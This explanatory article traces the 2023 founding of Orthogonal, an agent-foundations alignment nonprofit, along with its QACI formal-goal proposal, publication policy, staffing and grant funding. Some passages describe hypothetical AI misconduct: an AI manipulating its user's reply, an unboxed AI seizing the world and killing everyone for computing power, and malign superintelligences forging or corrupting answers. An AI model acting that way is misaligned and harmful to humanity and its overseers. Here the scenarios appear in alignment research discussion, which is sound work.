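# The founding of Orthogonal, Tamsin Leake's agent foundations organization, in 2023

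## Tamsin Leake's earlier work and the April 2023 announcement

Orthogonal is a small nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment. Tamsin Leake announced it on 19 April 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the field's writing first appears, in a post titled *Orthogonal: A new agent foundations alignment organization*. Leake posted the same text on the Effective Altruism Forum at the same time, with a link to Orthogonal's website. The post has fewer than 400 words, and nearly every sentence depends on an idea that its first readers already knew.

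Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers, or humanity at large, want it to pursue. Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), an essay for newcomers, starts from the most obvious method, in which people label outcomes good or bad and training pushes the system toward the good ones. But people sometimes label bad outcomes as good, so the system learns to produce things that merely look good. Even with perfect labels, the system may learn a proxy that matched the labels during training but differs from them in other situations. In a weak system, neither error need do much harm. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, would optimize very strongly for whatever target it had learned, so small errors in the target would matter a great deal.

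Agent foundations research asks what agents, goals and optimization are, in the hope that the answers will help align very capable AI. The Alignment Forum's *agent foundations* entry introduces the subject with questions such as how a mind can reason about a world too big for it to consider in full, and how one would write down the goal "maximize the number of diamond atoms". If the definition relies on classical physics and the AI then discovers quantum mechanics, "diamond atom" may no longer refer to anything, and the AI may end up caring about nothing. Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) describes the work as not really mathematics, where theorems need not match anything in reality, and not really science either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit most associated with this kind of research, introduced the term.

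### From "carado" to a research stipend

Leake's earlier posts on these forums appear under the name "carado". Leake later used the title "co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal" on that account's profile, but only "founder" in the announcement.

In the summer of 2022 Leake joined Refine, a three-month research incubator at the AI safety company Conjecture. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) lists Leake among the five members of the first cohort. It explains that Refine sought people with unusual ideas because most training programs attached newcomers to an established researcher and so passed on that researcher's view of the problem. Participants would receive a stipend and spend two weeks reading and debating, then ten weeks writing and getting feedback. The reading list included Wentworth's essay. The cohort began in France in August and was due to move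 to Conjecture's London offices later. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker focused particularly on AI risk, funded the program.

Refine failed by its own standard. Its organizer had wanted researchers with radically different agendas of their own, and scored the cohort zero out of five in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two participants had developed their own research bets, though these were not radically different from existing ones, and a third was still developing theirs. The organizer reported these outcomes without naming participants, so little can be inferred from the score about Leake in particular. On the positive side, the organizer noted that the cohort had published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and that several researchers had said participants finished with a deep model of the alignment problem.

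By early 2023 Leake was using the name "formal alignment" for a research direction and had surveyed the proposals that seemed to fit it. The approach is to write down, entirely in mathematics, a goal whose pursuit leads to good outcomes, and then build an AI that pursues it. Leake's main argument was that a correct goal would stay correct through a sudden jump in the AI's abilities. Whether maximizing a given mathematical expression leads to good outcomes has an objective answer, Leake reasoned, and in the limit that answer doesn't depend on what does the maximizing. Leake conceded that this only provides alignment *eventually*, and that something still has to keep the system safe until then, perhaps the order in which it acquires its abilities.

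The survey covered a handful of proposals, most of them by other people:

- June Ku's metaethical AI, which as Leake understood it tries to describe ethics directly.
- The "universal alignment test" of a forum user called plex, which would present the AI with an odd hypothesis about living in a simulation, chosen so that the AI has reason to align itself.
- Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, in which the AI adopts the values of its human predecessor. Leake noted that Kosoy had not designed it as a formal goal, but thought it might serve as one.
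- Leake's own "insulated goal-programs", which give the AI the simple goal of running a program that should eventually contain desirable worlds.

QACI, the proposal that Orthogonal went on to adopt, was already in the discussion too.

The LTFF then funded more of this work with a $30,000 grant to Leake, decided in February 2023. The fund's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists it as a six-month stipend for independent research "focused on formal alignment and agent foundations". The amount was unremarkable. In the same period the fund gave Wentworth $180,000 for one year, and its other six-month research stipends included one of $11,000 and one of $70,000. The fund had raised its bar at the end of 2022, when money for such projects became scarcer, and over the sixteen months the report covers it accepted half of the applications that it did not reject at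 first glance. The stipend is therefore evidence that at least one careful funder thought Leake worth supporting, but it is hard to say how strong that evidence is, because the report gives written reasons for only about fifteen of more than 300 grants and Leake's appears as one line in a table. The grant supported Leake as an independent researcher and was not seed money for an organization.

### What the announcement promised

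About two months later, Leake opened an announcement with "We are putting together Orthogonal". It described a nonprofit based in Europe but did not specify a country or legal form. Orthogonal's purpose was to solve alignment "in a manner which would scale to superintelligence". This rules out a good deal of ordinary safety work, such as methods that make present systems behave better but might stop working once a system becomes more capable than the people checking it.

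The "foremost agenda for the moment" was QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval. It is Leake's candidate for the formal goal, and it builds on what a person would have answered to a different question. Leake expected "significant progress on ambitious alignment within short timelines (months to years)". In this field "short timelines" usually means a belief that very powerful AI will arrive soon, so "months to years" could mean either how long the research would take or how long the world had before such AI arrived. On both readings Leake was promising quick results, but the post set no milestone and did not define "significant progress", so nobody could hold Orthogonal to a date.

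In the same sentence, Leake writes of producing "a bunch of dignity" in the face of high existential risk. The phrase almost certainly alludes to a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy, which is listed under 2 April 2022 in LessWrong's *information hazards* index. Yudkowsky thought survival very unlikely but urged people to improve the odds anyway, with dignity as the measure of how much they had done so. Leake's wording places Orthogonal near that outlook and makes the optimism about months to years a bit less straightforward, since one can expect real progress and still expect to fail.

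If money allowed, Orthogonal would also hire theorists who were not working on formal goals, provided their output was likely to help, "such as finding useful 'true names'". The term comes from Wentworth's essay, where it means a mathematical formulation of a concept that holds up even when something optimizes hard against it. Wentworth's example is an electronic device that might leak secrets through stray radio signals. If the designers ensure only that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, a clever eavesdropper can still recover information from subtler statistics, because zero correlation is only a proxy for "no leak". If they instead ensure zero *mutual information*, the eavesdropper can't learn anything about the internal signals from the leaked one.

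A toy case shows how correlation and mutual information differ. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². The correlation between X and Y is exactly zero, but anyone who learns that Y = 0 knows that X = 0. The mutual information I(X;Y) is about 0.92 bits, and it would be zero only if X and Y were independent.

A formal-goal project would understandably want people who are good at this, because a goal that a superintelligence will maximize can't contain any concept that fails under optimization pressure. Leake noted in the survey that the proposals relied on finding true names. PreDCA needs them for causality and agency. QACI needs a way to pick out a particular piece of data in the world and swap it for a counterfactual alternative. Wentworth acknowledges that few people have ever found such a formulation first-hand, but insists that it can be done, citing mutual information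 as proof. The hiring plan was in effect a bet that other theorists would supply parts that Leake's team could use.

Leake then related Orthogonal to other people's strategies, saying it aimed to be the sort of "object-level research which cyborgism would want to accelerate", that is, research on the alignment problem itself rather than on ways to speed up such research. Kees and janus proposed cyborgism in *Cyborgism* (2023) as a way to use language models to extend a human researcher's thinking while the human keeps control of its direction. Their standard example is Loom, an interface that generates many continuations of a text as a branching tree. The human prunes the branches that go off track and follows the ones that seem promising. Kees and janus preferred this to building autonomous research assistants, because making a model more goal-directed and coherent also brings dangerous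 agents closer. The idea was attracting some interest that spring. A beginner's guide, *the compleat cybornaut* (2023), mentions work on it in that year's editions of two training programs, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS.

*Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022) argued for moving effort from technical work to delaying dangerous AI, and recommended that roughly 40 to 60 percent of alignment researchers switch. In an early reply, the commenter Linch used rough numbers to question this. If there are 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing AI capabilities, slowing the 30,000 looks about a hundred times less efficient per person than adding to the work of the 300. Leake did not take a side on how to divide the labor. When other organizations restrained their AI systems to buy time, Orthogonal intended "to be the research that this time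 is being bought for". The pitch is appealing because delay is worth much more if someone uses it to solve the problem, but it assumes that Orthogonal's research would succeed given the extra years, which is the point most in dispute.

Leake wrote that Orthogonal largely shared MIRI's model of AI risk and would like to talk with MIRI about research and strategy, since MIRI seemed to have the most experience of doing agent foundations inside an organization rather than alone. She did not mention any agreement with MIRI in the post.

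Leake used the rest of the announcement to appeal for support. Leake wrote that "several promising researchers" intended to work full-time and several more were considering it, but did not name any of them. With "adequate funding", Orthogonal would run a fellowship in which people who had already shown interest in the research could work alongside the team and test their fit. Orthogonal might also want help with engineering, management and operations, and it was looking for money for all of this, though Leake did not say how much.

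### The publication policy

Orthogonal also announced that it would be careful about what it published. Leake promised "significant caution with regards to AI capability exfohazards", a word then less than a year old. Yudkowsky (2022) proposed it in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* to separate two kinds of dangerous information. He wanted to keep "infohazard" for information that harms the person who hears it and that they would rather not be told, such as a spoiler for a novel. After trying "sociohazard" and "outfohazard", he settled on "exfohazard" for information that society would much prefer nobody had, even if it might benefit the individual who knows it, such as a cheap recipe for nuclear weapons from household materials. In alignment research, the usual worry is an insight that makes AI more powerful, since someone trying to understand how agents work may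 stumble on a way to build better ones.

Leake pointed to a policy from Conjecture, the company that had hosted Refine, as "a sensible precedent" for sharing information within the organization. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sorts every project into one of three levels. Secret projects have a written list of the individuals who may know about them, private projects are open to specified groups, and public projects are open to anybody. Any new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities should start out secret. A private project can become public only if all of its members agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve.

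The rules are this strict because the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret. If each person keeps all the secrets with probability p, independently of the others, then a group of n people keeps them with probability pⁿ. For 30 people, that is 74 percent if each is 99 percent reliable, 21 percent if each is 95 percent reliable, and 4 percent if each is 90 percent reliable. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with a whole company will leak. Orthogonal had only a handful of people, so its risk was lower. Five people who are each 95 percent reliable would keep their secrets about 77 percent of the time. In the announcement, Leake cited the document as a precedent without adopting its rules, so it is unclear from the announcement whether Orthogonal ever had its own secrecy lists or coordinator.

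The default for the outside world would be "unlisted posts", which ordinarily means pages that anyone with the link can open but that do not appear in a site's listings. Orthogonal's donation page has almost identical text but says "locked posts" instead. A locked post would normally require a password or permission, which is much stricter, since people can forward a link to anyone. The change may reflect a stricter policy or just a different word for the same practice. Leake did not explain it in either place.

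Either default is in some tension with the rest of the appeal. Leake was asking strangers to study the research agenda before applying and donors to fund it, and both groups could judge only what Orthogonal chose to show them.

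## The plan to give an AI a mathematically stated goal

Leake, again posting as carado (2023), explained the thinking behind Orthogonal in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* on 5 May, sixteen days after announcing the organization. The plan has the same two parts as the "formal alignment" of Leake's earlier posts. The first is a formal goal, for which QACI was the best candidate. The second is an AI that takes such a goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. There was no public candidate for the AI.

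Leake arrived at this division by a method that Orthogonal calls backchaining. It starts with an at least remotely plausible story in which the world survives the arrival of superintelligence, then works out what has to exist for the story to come true. In Leake's story, a very powerful AI pursues a goal that its designers chose. That requires someone to build an AI whose goal people can choose, and someone to write a goal worth choosing. Leake set aside questions that the story doesn't depend on, such as what GPT-4 wants, as likely confusions. One commenter replied that these were the interesting questions, since the minds people hope to protect are minds that want things.

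Leake did not think the language models of 2023 pursued goals coherently enough for the plan to apply to them, but feared that the same technology would eventually produce a strong agent with a coherent goal nobody had picked. This was the reasoning behind the slogan "You do not align AI; you build aligned AI." Existing models could still help with the design work, and Leake imagined asking the large AI companies to join once a design existed. Leake doubted that the plan would save half of all possible futures, or perhaps even a tenth, and argued only that it would account for most of the futures that survive.

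Part of Leake's case rests on survivorship. She argued that nobody has seen a strong coherent agent because everyone died in the worlds where someone built one without aligning it. One reader called this an unverifiable claim about parallel worlds. Another suggested that people have so far lacked the computing power and the experiments, which seems the better explanation because it accounts for the same history without any strange coincidences. Leake's argument shows at most that our survival is weak evidence of safety, and it gives no reason to think that anyone was ever close to building such an agent.

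The goal has to be mathematical because an AI's concepts change as it learns, as in the example of the diamond atoms. Even if engineers found the pattern inside an AI that corresponds to "person" and wrote a goal in terms of it, that pattern might split in two or disappear when the AI redesigned itself. A mathematical expression doesn't change in this way. An AI's guess about the ten-billionth digit of pi may improve, but the digit stays the same. Leake considers a formal goal good if an oracle with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions if given that goal. The remaining job is to build a limited AI that approximates the oracle well enough.

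A commenter objected that an AI's mathematics could drift too, since philosophers still argue about the foundations of mathematics. This looks like a minor worry for QACI, because those arguments mostly concern infinities much larger than the countable sets QACI uses.

### How QACI uses a person's answer

Leake and Persson published the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (2023). Leake's *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan* is an easier introduction to the same formulas, in which characters from an anime series work them out on a whiteboard.

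Before the AI runs, someone's computer generates a very large random file, the question blob, and the person looks at it. It is noise, so nothing more happens. But the person has decided in advance that if the file had contained a readable question, they would have spent some time, perhaps a week, working on a reply, and saved it as a second file, the answer blob. QACI is built on what that second file would have contained. The "interval" in the name is the time between the two files, and it is counterfactual because nobody ever puts the question to the person.

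An AI that asks its user what to do can manipulate the user into giving a convenient reply. Under this plan, the interval is over before the AI starts, so the AI can't influence the reply and can only try to work out what it would have been.

The mathematics has to pick out this person and these files without using any words like "person" or "file". It starts from all possible universes, each of them a computation that begins from some starting tape on a quantum Turing machine (an idealized quantum computer), with more weight on simpler tapes. Within each universe it searches for the blobs. Searching for a blob *b* means summing over pairs of programs, *f* and *g*:

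- *f* takes the state of the whole world at a moment, ω, and splits it into *b* and a second string τ, which holds everything else.
- *g* takes τ and any blob of the same length and puts a world back together.

So to swap the question for another, you run *g* with the same τ and a different blob. Each pair contributes a weight of

K(f, g) · D(ω) · average over b′ of [ S(ω, ω′) / (R(g) + R(f)) ]

Here K(f, g) is larger for simpler pairs of programs, and D(ω) is the weight of that world-state in the distribution being searched. The average runs over all replacement blobs b′, and ω′ is the world that *g* builds from b′ and τ. S(ω, ω′) measures how much of their past the two worlds share, which discourages a *g* that changes the past when it should only change a file. R(g) and R(f) are the running times of the two programs. If *f* finds the blob in several world-states, only those with the greatest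 D(ω) count. These should normally be the earliest ones, so that an attacker can't take over the search by planting copies later. Leake and Persson call the whole function Loc.

The central formula, in slightly simplified notation, is

QACI(α, γ, ξ, q′)(π) = Σ Loc(α, F(γ(q′)), Sign(π, q′), ξ)(ρ), summed over all ρ

- α is the initial state of a hypothetical universe.
- γ is a location of the question blob *q* in that universe. It works as a function: γ(q) is the world as it was, and γ(q′) is the world in which the file contained q′ instead.
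- ξ is information that the separate searches share, such as how to read the memory of a particular laptop, so that the formula penalizes its complexity only once.
- q′ is the counterfactual question and π is a candidate answer.
- F(γ(q′)) is the distribution of world-states that follow γ(q′), with more weight on those that come sooner.
- Sign(π, q′) is the answer with a signature in front, computed from both π and q′.
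- ρ is a location of the signed answer, and Loc gives its weight.

The formula takes the world in which the file had held q′ and weights each possible answer by how easily programs find it, with the right signature, in what comes next.

The cryptographic signature keeps the search from favoring whichever strings are easiest to find, whether or not anyone wrote them as answers. One reader under the formalization called the signing "a very unorthodox choice" and couldn't see any purpose for it. The signature is 2³¹ bits long, or about 268 megabytes. According to Leake and Persson, the function that produces it must be one that people can compute outside the AI but that the AI can't compute, even by superintelligently clever tricks. It must also take longer to compute than *f* and *g* can run, since otherwise *f* could make up a signed answer without finding one in the world. They suggested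 a function that needs a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to classical ones.

### From answers to actions

The first counterfactual question is a plain sentence like "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the right length. The formula treats the answer as a mathematical expression, which should evaluate to a scoring function *u* that assigns every possible action a number between 0 and 1.

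A week is a short time to decide what a superintelligence should do, so the answer may itself contain a call to QACI with a new question, such as "here is what I have worked out so far". The next counterfactual version of the person reads the notes, spends another week, and passes on better ones. These calls can branch and be used to check one another's answers. Because the answer is mathematics that nobody has to compute in practice, it can even include questions no computer can settle, such as whether a given program ever halts.

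The last step combines the answers across all hypotheses. If Leake and Persson's functions are combined by simple averaging, an action *a* gets

Score(a) = Σ w(h) · P(u | h) · u(a), summed over all *h* and *u*

A hypothesis *h* consists of a starting state α, the shared information ξ, and locations for the question blob and two "observation" blobs. The observations are huge files, which might include a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's own code and a language model. One dates from before the question and the other from after it, and together they help to identify the universe and moment the formula is about. The weight w(h) is the product of its parts' weights. P(u | h) is the share of the answers under *h* that produce the scoring function *u*. These shares add up to 1, so a hypothesis keeps its full weight even if its answer is hard to find.

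In the physics that Leake and Persson sketch, a starting tape that spells out the number *n* in binary gets a weight proportional to 1/(n + 1)². In an invented example, one universe's tape holds five 1s and another's holds six, which spell 31 and 63, so their weights are 1/32² = 2⁻¹⁰ and 1/64² = 2⁻¹². No real universe with people in it would have so short a tape. If the blobs are equally easy to find in both universes and each universe yields one scoring function, dividing by the total gives the two functions weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

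| | World 1 (weight 0.8) | World 2 (weight 0.2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Action B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The AI should choose A, but only because World 1 has more than 62.5 percent of the weight. If the two weights were equal, A would score 0.50 and B would win. The weights here differ by a factor of four, which is only two bits of simplicity, and simplicity depends on the universal machine used to measure it. With realistic hypotheses, the gaps might be so large that this never matters, but the formalization doesn't guarantee it.

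The AI takes Score as its input, returns a single action, perhaps a command for a computer to run, and stops. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, Leake had already reasoned that one decision is enough, because the decision can be to run the AI again with different inputs. Leake also hoped that the counterfactual person could pick a decision theory and solve embedded agency, the problem of how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. The designers would then not have to solve these two hard problems themselves, but they would have to trust the person to do so.

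### What was missing in 2023

Nobody can compute Score, because it sums over infinitely many universes and over programs that always halt, and no general procedure can identify those programs. Leake replied that people often make reasonable guesses about intractable questions. For example, an exact prediction of what a friend is thinking about would require computing the history of the universe up to that friend, yet anyone can guess. This is a fair answer to the objection that an uncomputable goal is useless, but it is less reassuring about this particular goal, which may depend on what someone would write after thousands of imaginary weeks of passing notes to themselves.

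Several components were also placeholders. Leake and Persson had not specified the signature function, and they marked their rule for combining scoring functions as a "maybe". They gave a bargaining method called Rose as an alternative that might resist threats.

Leake was particularly unsure whether the blobs single out our world. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, an alien superintelligence could generate random files and, in some branch, forge the question blob exactly. Making the file longer helps less than one might expect, because each extra bit makes the forgery rarer but also makes the branch in which the real person's computer produced that same file equally rarer. The observations should help more, because they contain a lot of Earth's history, but Leake wanted someone with a better grasp of physics to look at the problem.

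The biggest gap was the second half of the plan, building an AI that would pursue the goal. The formalization treats the AI as a function that takes a scoring function and returns an action, with no account of how to build one. Leake left this out on purpose, considering work on an AI that pursues a formal goal "a lot more hazardous", and asked people with insights to get in touch privately and not publish them. The dialogue does state one demanding requirement, that the designers confine the AI so strictly that its one chosen action is its only useful influence on the world. The AI would care only about its mathematical problem, so given the chance it would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power.

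Under an earlier post about QACI, a commenter had complained that nobody knew how to make such an AI, and that deciding what to do with one wasn't really the difficult part. Leake thought that deciding what to ask it to do was a difficult part. Both could be right, because a good formal goal would be real progress even with no AI to pursue it, as another reader there argued, but nobody could use the goal without the AI.

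### Objections and replies

One reader of the May post wanted to see the approach applied first to easier problems, such as corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction and shutdown) and diamond maximization. The reader thought a good strategy should work a little when the AI is a little capable, and shouldn't need the hardest problem solved before it does anything. A reader commenting on the dialogue likewise complained that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent to start working at all.

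The reply on Orthogonal's behalf was that maximizing diamonds is a harder goal to specify. It requires defining a diamond in terms that hold under any change in physics, while QACI only has to identify a blob of data with a causal link to a person. If the person in the interval wanted diamonds, QACI would maximize diamonds. Orthogonal had also recently changed QACI to score actions instead of whole worlds, so a weaker AI could output something modest, like readable advice.

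This deals with diamonds but not with the underlying request for a smaller case where one could see the method succeed or fail. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules, was an obvious candidate. The dialogue uses it to introduce blob location, and one could try to locate and replace a blob there, but neither the dialogue nor the formalization reports such a test. The reply on corrigibility was that a stronger system might output instructions for achieving it, which assumes that the system already works.

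Other readers doubted that a formula could capture morality at all. One wrote that their own moral judgment relied on fuzzy recognition of features, which no simple mathematics could capture, and that they wouldn't trust a formula to run their own life, let alone an AI. Another said there is no equation for rescuing someone from a burning house. These comments seem to have drawn no direct reply, but the design of QACI addresses most of their objections. The formula points to a person and relies on that person's fuzzy moral judgment, so it contains no theory of morality. The person must eventually return a scoring function, but that function can be another call to QACI, in which the person reads a description of an action and says how good it is.

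Under this design, everything unavoidably depends on whose judgment is used. According to the reply about diamonds, QACI does hand power to the human user, but this is not an issue because it was the intention. That leaves the issue unresolved for everyone else. Another problem is that the user's values date from before the launch, though Leake argued that a reasonable person would ask for a world in which people can keep revising their values.

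A more technical objection concerned the long chains of imaginary weeks. Over a million intervals, the person will at some point get hit by a truck or spill coffee on the keyboard. If each interval independently has a one in a million chance of failing, a chain of a million has a 63 percent chance of breaking. Leake proposed putting slightly different versions of each question to many copies of the person and ignoring garbled replies. This works very well for accidents. With three copies at each step, any one of which is enough, the chance of a break falls to about one in a trillion.

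Redundancy does not protect against an intelligent adversary. If somebody launches an unaligned superintelligence during a counterfactual interval, it could write any answer, and Leake admitted that it could also corrupt the cross-checking copies. The danger is reduced because every interval begins from the same moment in the past. A million reruns of a week in which nobody was close to building such an AI are much safer than the next million weeks. But the notes that the person receives would contain increasingly advanced ideas, possibly including how to build one, and Leake listed this among the unsolved problems.

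In a later exchange, a reader assumed for the sake of argument that 5 percent of the weight is on hypotheses whose answers come from something malign. Averaging lets the malign answers influence every decision, so the reader suggested picking one hypothesis at random, which gives a 95 percent chance of a benign result. Averaging may be safer. Since scores run from 0 to 1, a 5 percent share can only overturn a choice between two actions if their average scores from the honest answers are within about 0.053 of each other. If honest people score catastrophes near 0 and good outcomes near 1, the malign share can't bring about a catastrophe, whereas picking at random carries a 5 percent risk of one. The malign share could still influence the choice among actions that the honest answers rate about equally, and there may be a great many of those.

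The same reader raised a problem with the mathematics. Answers are expressions in a formal language, and they may call QACI. But the definition of QACI includes the rule for evaluating those expressions, and by Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth, a sufficiently rich language can't define its own evaluation rule. For example, if the person's answer to a question is "return 0 if this query returns 1, and otherwise return 1", no value is consistent with it. The likely repair, similar to one the reader suggested, is to put the calls in levels, so that an answer can only call QACI at a level below its own. That would rule out the paradox and still allow very long chains of notes. Needing this repair would mean that the 2023 formula, taken literally, did not yet define a goal for every answer the person might give.

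## Staff, funding and location

The QACI formalization credits the work to "Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson at Orthogonal" and thanks a forum user called mesaoptimizer for help in putting the post together. This is the firmest evidence of who worked at Orthogonal in 2023. It places Persson at the organization but doesn't establish whether mesaoptimizer worked there, since authors also thank friends and unpaid readers.

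Leake's other statements suggest a larger group. The April announcement mentioned unnamed researchers who intended to join full-time. Orthogonal had no money yet, so this was a weak commitment and is better evidence of interest than of staff. In the May plan, Leake wrote that "now other researchers as well" thought the agenda deserved much more investigation. A donor's comment on Orthogonal's donation page also vouches for its "members" without naming them.

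Outside estimates of the staff were small. One from late 2023 put about three full-time people on QACI, with a question mark beside the number. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a survey of the field's research agendas, names Leake and Persson and gives a range of one to ten. It gives the same range for many other small agendas, so the range is more of a size category than a headcount. Two or three people seems most likely, though outsiders could easily miss one or two quiet collaborators in an organization that published cautiously.

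Leake's later forum profile has the title "co-founder and head of research", which implies at least one other founder, though the donation page still has only "founder". The profile, the announcement, the May plan, the formalization and the donation page don't identify that person or include a staff list. Persson is an obvious candidate as the only other person with a credit at Orthogonal, but co-writing the mathematics doesn't make someone a founder. "Head of research" might mean that the other founder handled management and operations, which Leake had been seeking help with in April, or it might mean very little, because titles in a group this small are often informal.

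Leake hoped to run a fellowship if funding allowed. The grants that followed look large enough for a modest program, but there is no public sign of a call for applications, a cohort or a former fellow, and the donation page still describes the fellowship as a hope. There is no good reason to assume that a short private trial with one or two acquaintances took place, though one would have served the stated purpose of testing fit and could have left no public record.

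### A European project with an American host

Leake again describes Orthogonal as "based in Europe" on the donation page, without naming a country or city. Leake's time in France with the Refine incubator is weak evidence of where Orthogonal's people lived a year later. They may not have shared an office.

The donation page also includes the line "Orthogonal is hosted at Ashgro Inc". Ashgro is a fiscal sponsor in the United States, a registered charity that receives and administers donations for projects without charitable status of their own. Donors legally give the money to the sponsor, which spends it on the project's work and keeps the accounts. This saves a new group from having to register a charity. It also lets foundations and American taxpayers give to an American charity, which is usually much simpler for them than giving to a few researchers abroad.

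The grant table for the second half of 2023 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2023), which organizes grant rounds for a few large donors, shows the same arrangement. Orthogonal's row lists Ashgro as the recipient and "General Support of Orthogonal" as the purpose. When an organization is itself a charity, as FAR AI is, the table lists it as the recipient and "General Support" as the purpose.

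This arrangement was common. Timaeus, another AI safety research group, received its money through Ashgro in the same round. Even Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and was giving out grants that summer, received its SFF money through another charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. By the following year, Ashgro regularly hosted projects in the field and was also the recipient for Apart Research, Decode Research and AI Safety Info.

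Because Orthogonal was sponsored by Ashgro, the word "nonprofit" leaves its own legal status unclear. It could mean that Orthogonal had registered an association or foundation somewhere in Europe, or only that it had no owners and no commercial purpose. Leake did not name a registered entity. The distinction mattered little to donors, since Ashgro was the charity legally responsible for the money. It would matter more to employees, whose contracts and taxes would depend on who the employer was and in which country.

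### How the 2023 grants were decided

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the largest donors to AI safety work, provided all the funding listed for Orthogonal. He gave it through two programs with overlapping processes.

The larger part of the funding came through Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone Infrastructure opened in June 2023, less than two months after Leake's announcement. Its organizers thought that existing funders took too long and that donors often held back to see whether others would pay first. They promised an application form that took an hour or two and an answer within sixty days. They invited requests from $5,000 to $5 million and started with a budget of $5 million. Projects without a charitable sponsor could also apply, and Lightspeed offered to arrange one through Hack Club Bank.

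About five evaluators judged the applications. The organizers chose them partly for their networks, so that they would know some of the applicants or their references. Each evaluator had a budget and stated how valuable each project would be at different levels of funding. An algorithm then worked out what each evaluator would fund if acting alone. When several evaluators wanted to fund the same thing, they split the cost, and each put the money they got back toward the next items on their own list. The process repeated until almost nothing was left to refund.

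This means that the size of a large grant doesn't show whether one evaluator or all five supported the project. If one evaluator thinks a project deserves $493,000 and the other four would give it nothing, the first pays the full amount. If all five think it deserves $493,000, each gets four-fifths back and pays $98,600, and the project receives the same total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledges this about its own version of the process, which it designed to favor projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". Lightspeed was in large part a spinoff of that process.

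The second part was a Speculation Grant, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) awards before its main round has finished. According to SFF's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023), applicants who asked by 20 June could receive approval in as little as a week. SFF expected to make most of these decisions by 25 July and to send out most of the money by 29 August. The people who approve Speculation Grants draw on individual balances, which SFF replenishes when it settles the grants at the end of a round, so in effect they bet on which applicants will do well in the main round.

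That summer, Lightspeed let the people who made SFF's Speculation Grants spend their SFF balances on its urgent applicants too, so Orthogonal could have received a Speculation Grant after applying to either program. The decision probably came by the end of July on both schedules. Lightspeed told applicants to expect its remaining decisions in mid-August and the money by the end of that month, about four months after Leake asked for funding.

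### What the grants added up to

The SFF table lists a Lightspeed recommendation of $493,000 for Orthogonal, of which $438,000 was a first tranche, leaving $55,000 for a second. It also lists a Speculation Grant of $275,000. According to a footnote, this grant replaced the second tranche, so adding it to the full recommendation, for a total of $768,000, would wrongly include the $55,000.

| Part of the funding | Amount | Included in the intended total? |
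|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed, first tranche | $438,000 | Yes |
| Lightspeed, second tranche | $55,000 | No, the Speculation Grant replaced it |
| Speculation Grant | $275,000 | Yes |
| **Intended total** | **$713,000** | |

Four rows in the table have this footnote, but only Orthogonal's requires adding the first tranche to the Speculation Grant. In the other three, the first tranche was zero, so the intended total is just the Speculation Grant.

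SFF normally deducts a Speculation Grant from what the main process recommends, or pays only the Speculation Grant if that is larger. Deducting it from the whole Lightspeed recommendation would have left Orthogonal with $493,000. Because the deduction applied only to the second tranche, Orthogonal was due $220,000 more. SFF did not explain why it exempted the first tranche, but Lightspeed may have already committed the money.

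SFF's own evaluators recommended no further funding for Orthogonal. Lightspeed had decided first, and SFF took its decisions into account to avoid funding the same work twice. An evaluator who liked Orthogonal could therefore reasonably have concluded that it already had enough money.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives a much smaller figure of $55,000 for QACI's publicly announced funding in 2023 and 2024. This is exactly the size of the second tranche. Someone probably copied the amount from a list of grants that recorded the tranche separately, without the footnote. If so, the survey included only the part of the package that Orthogonal was not supposed to receive and left out the $713,000 meant for it. Another figure in circulation, "$438,000+", is the first tranche alone.

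Orthogonal's $493,000 Lightspeed award is the highest in the table, ahead of FAR AI's $472,577 and the $404,200 for a project on AI safety litigation. The average across the more than ninety projects with a Lightspeed amount is about $100,000. Some other theoretical work received much less than Orthogonal, including $269,200 for a project called Hebbar Cognition Theory and $100,400 for Jha Agent Foundations Research, though these seem to have been individuals or very small teams. Across both programs, the combined recommendations for FAR AI ($876,577) and SecureDNA ($835,930), which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA, were higher than Orthogonal's.

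One rejected applicant reported that, according to the rejection email, Lightspeed had received 600 applications asking for about $150 million by default and $350 million at most. Lightspeed eventually recommended $9.62 million, or about 6 percent of the default requests. The applicant had estimated about 3 percent, based on the original $5 million. The number of projects in the table suggests that roughly one application in six got something, so an award was not extremely rare. Orthogonal's award was unusually large, however, which means that at least one evaluator with a substantial budget rated the project very highly.

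The $713,000 let Orthogonal plan for years of work, but the organization depended heavily on a single donor. Ignoring taxes, overheads and any fee for Ashgro, the money would pay one researcher for almost twelve years, or three for about four years, at the rate of Leake's earlier LTFF stipend of $30,000 for six months. At Wentworth's $180,000 a year, it would pay one researcher for about four years. It was also much larger than the only private gift whose size is public, $15,000 from a forum reader.

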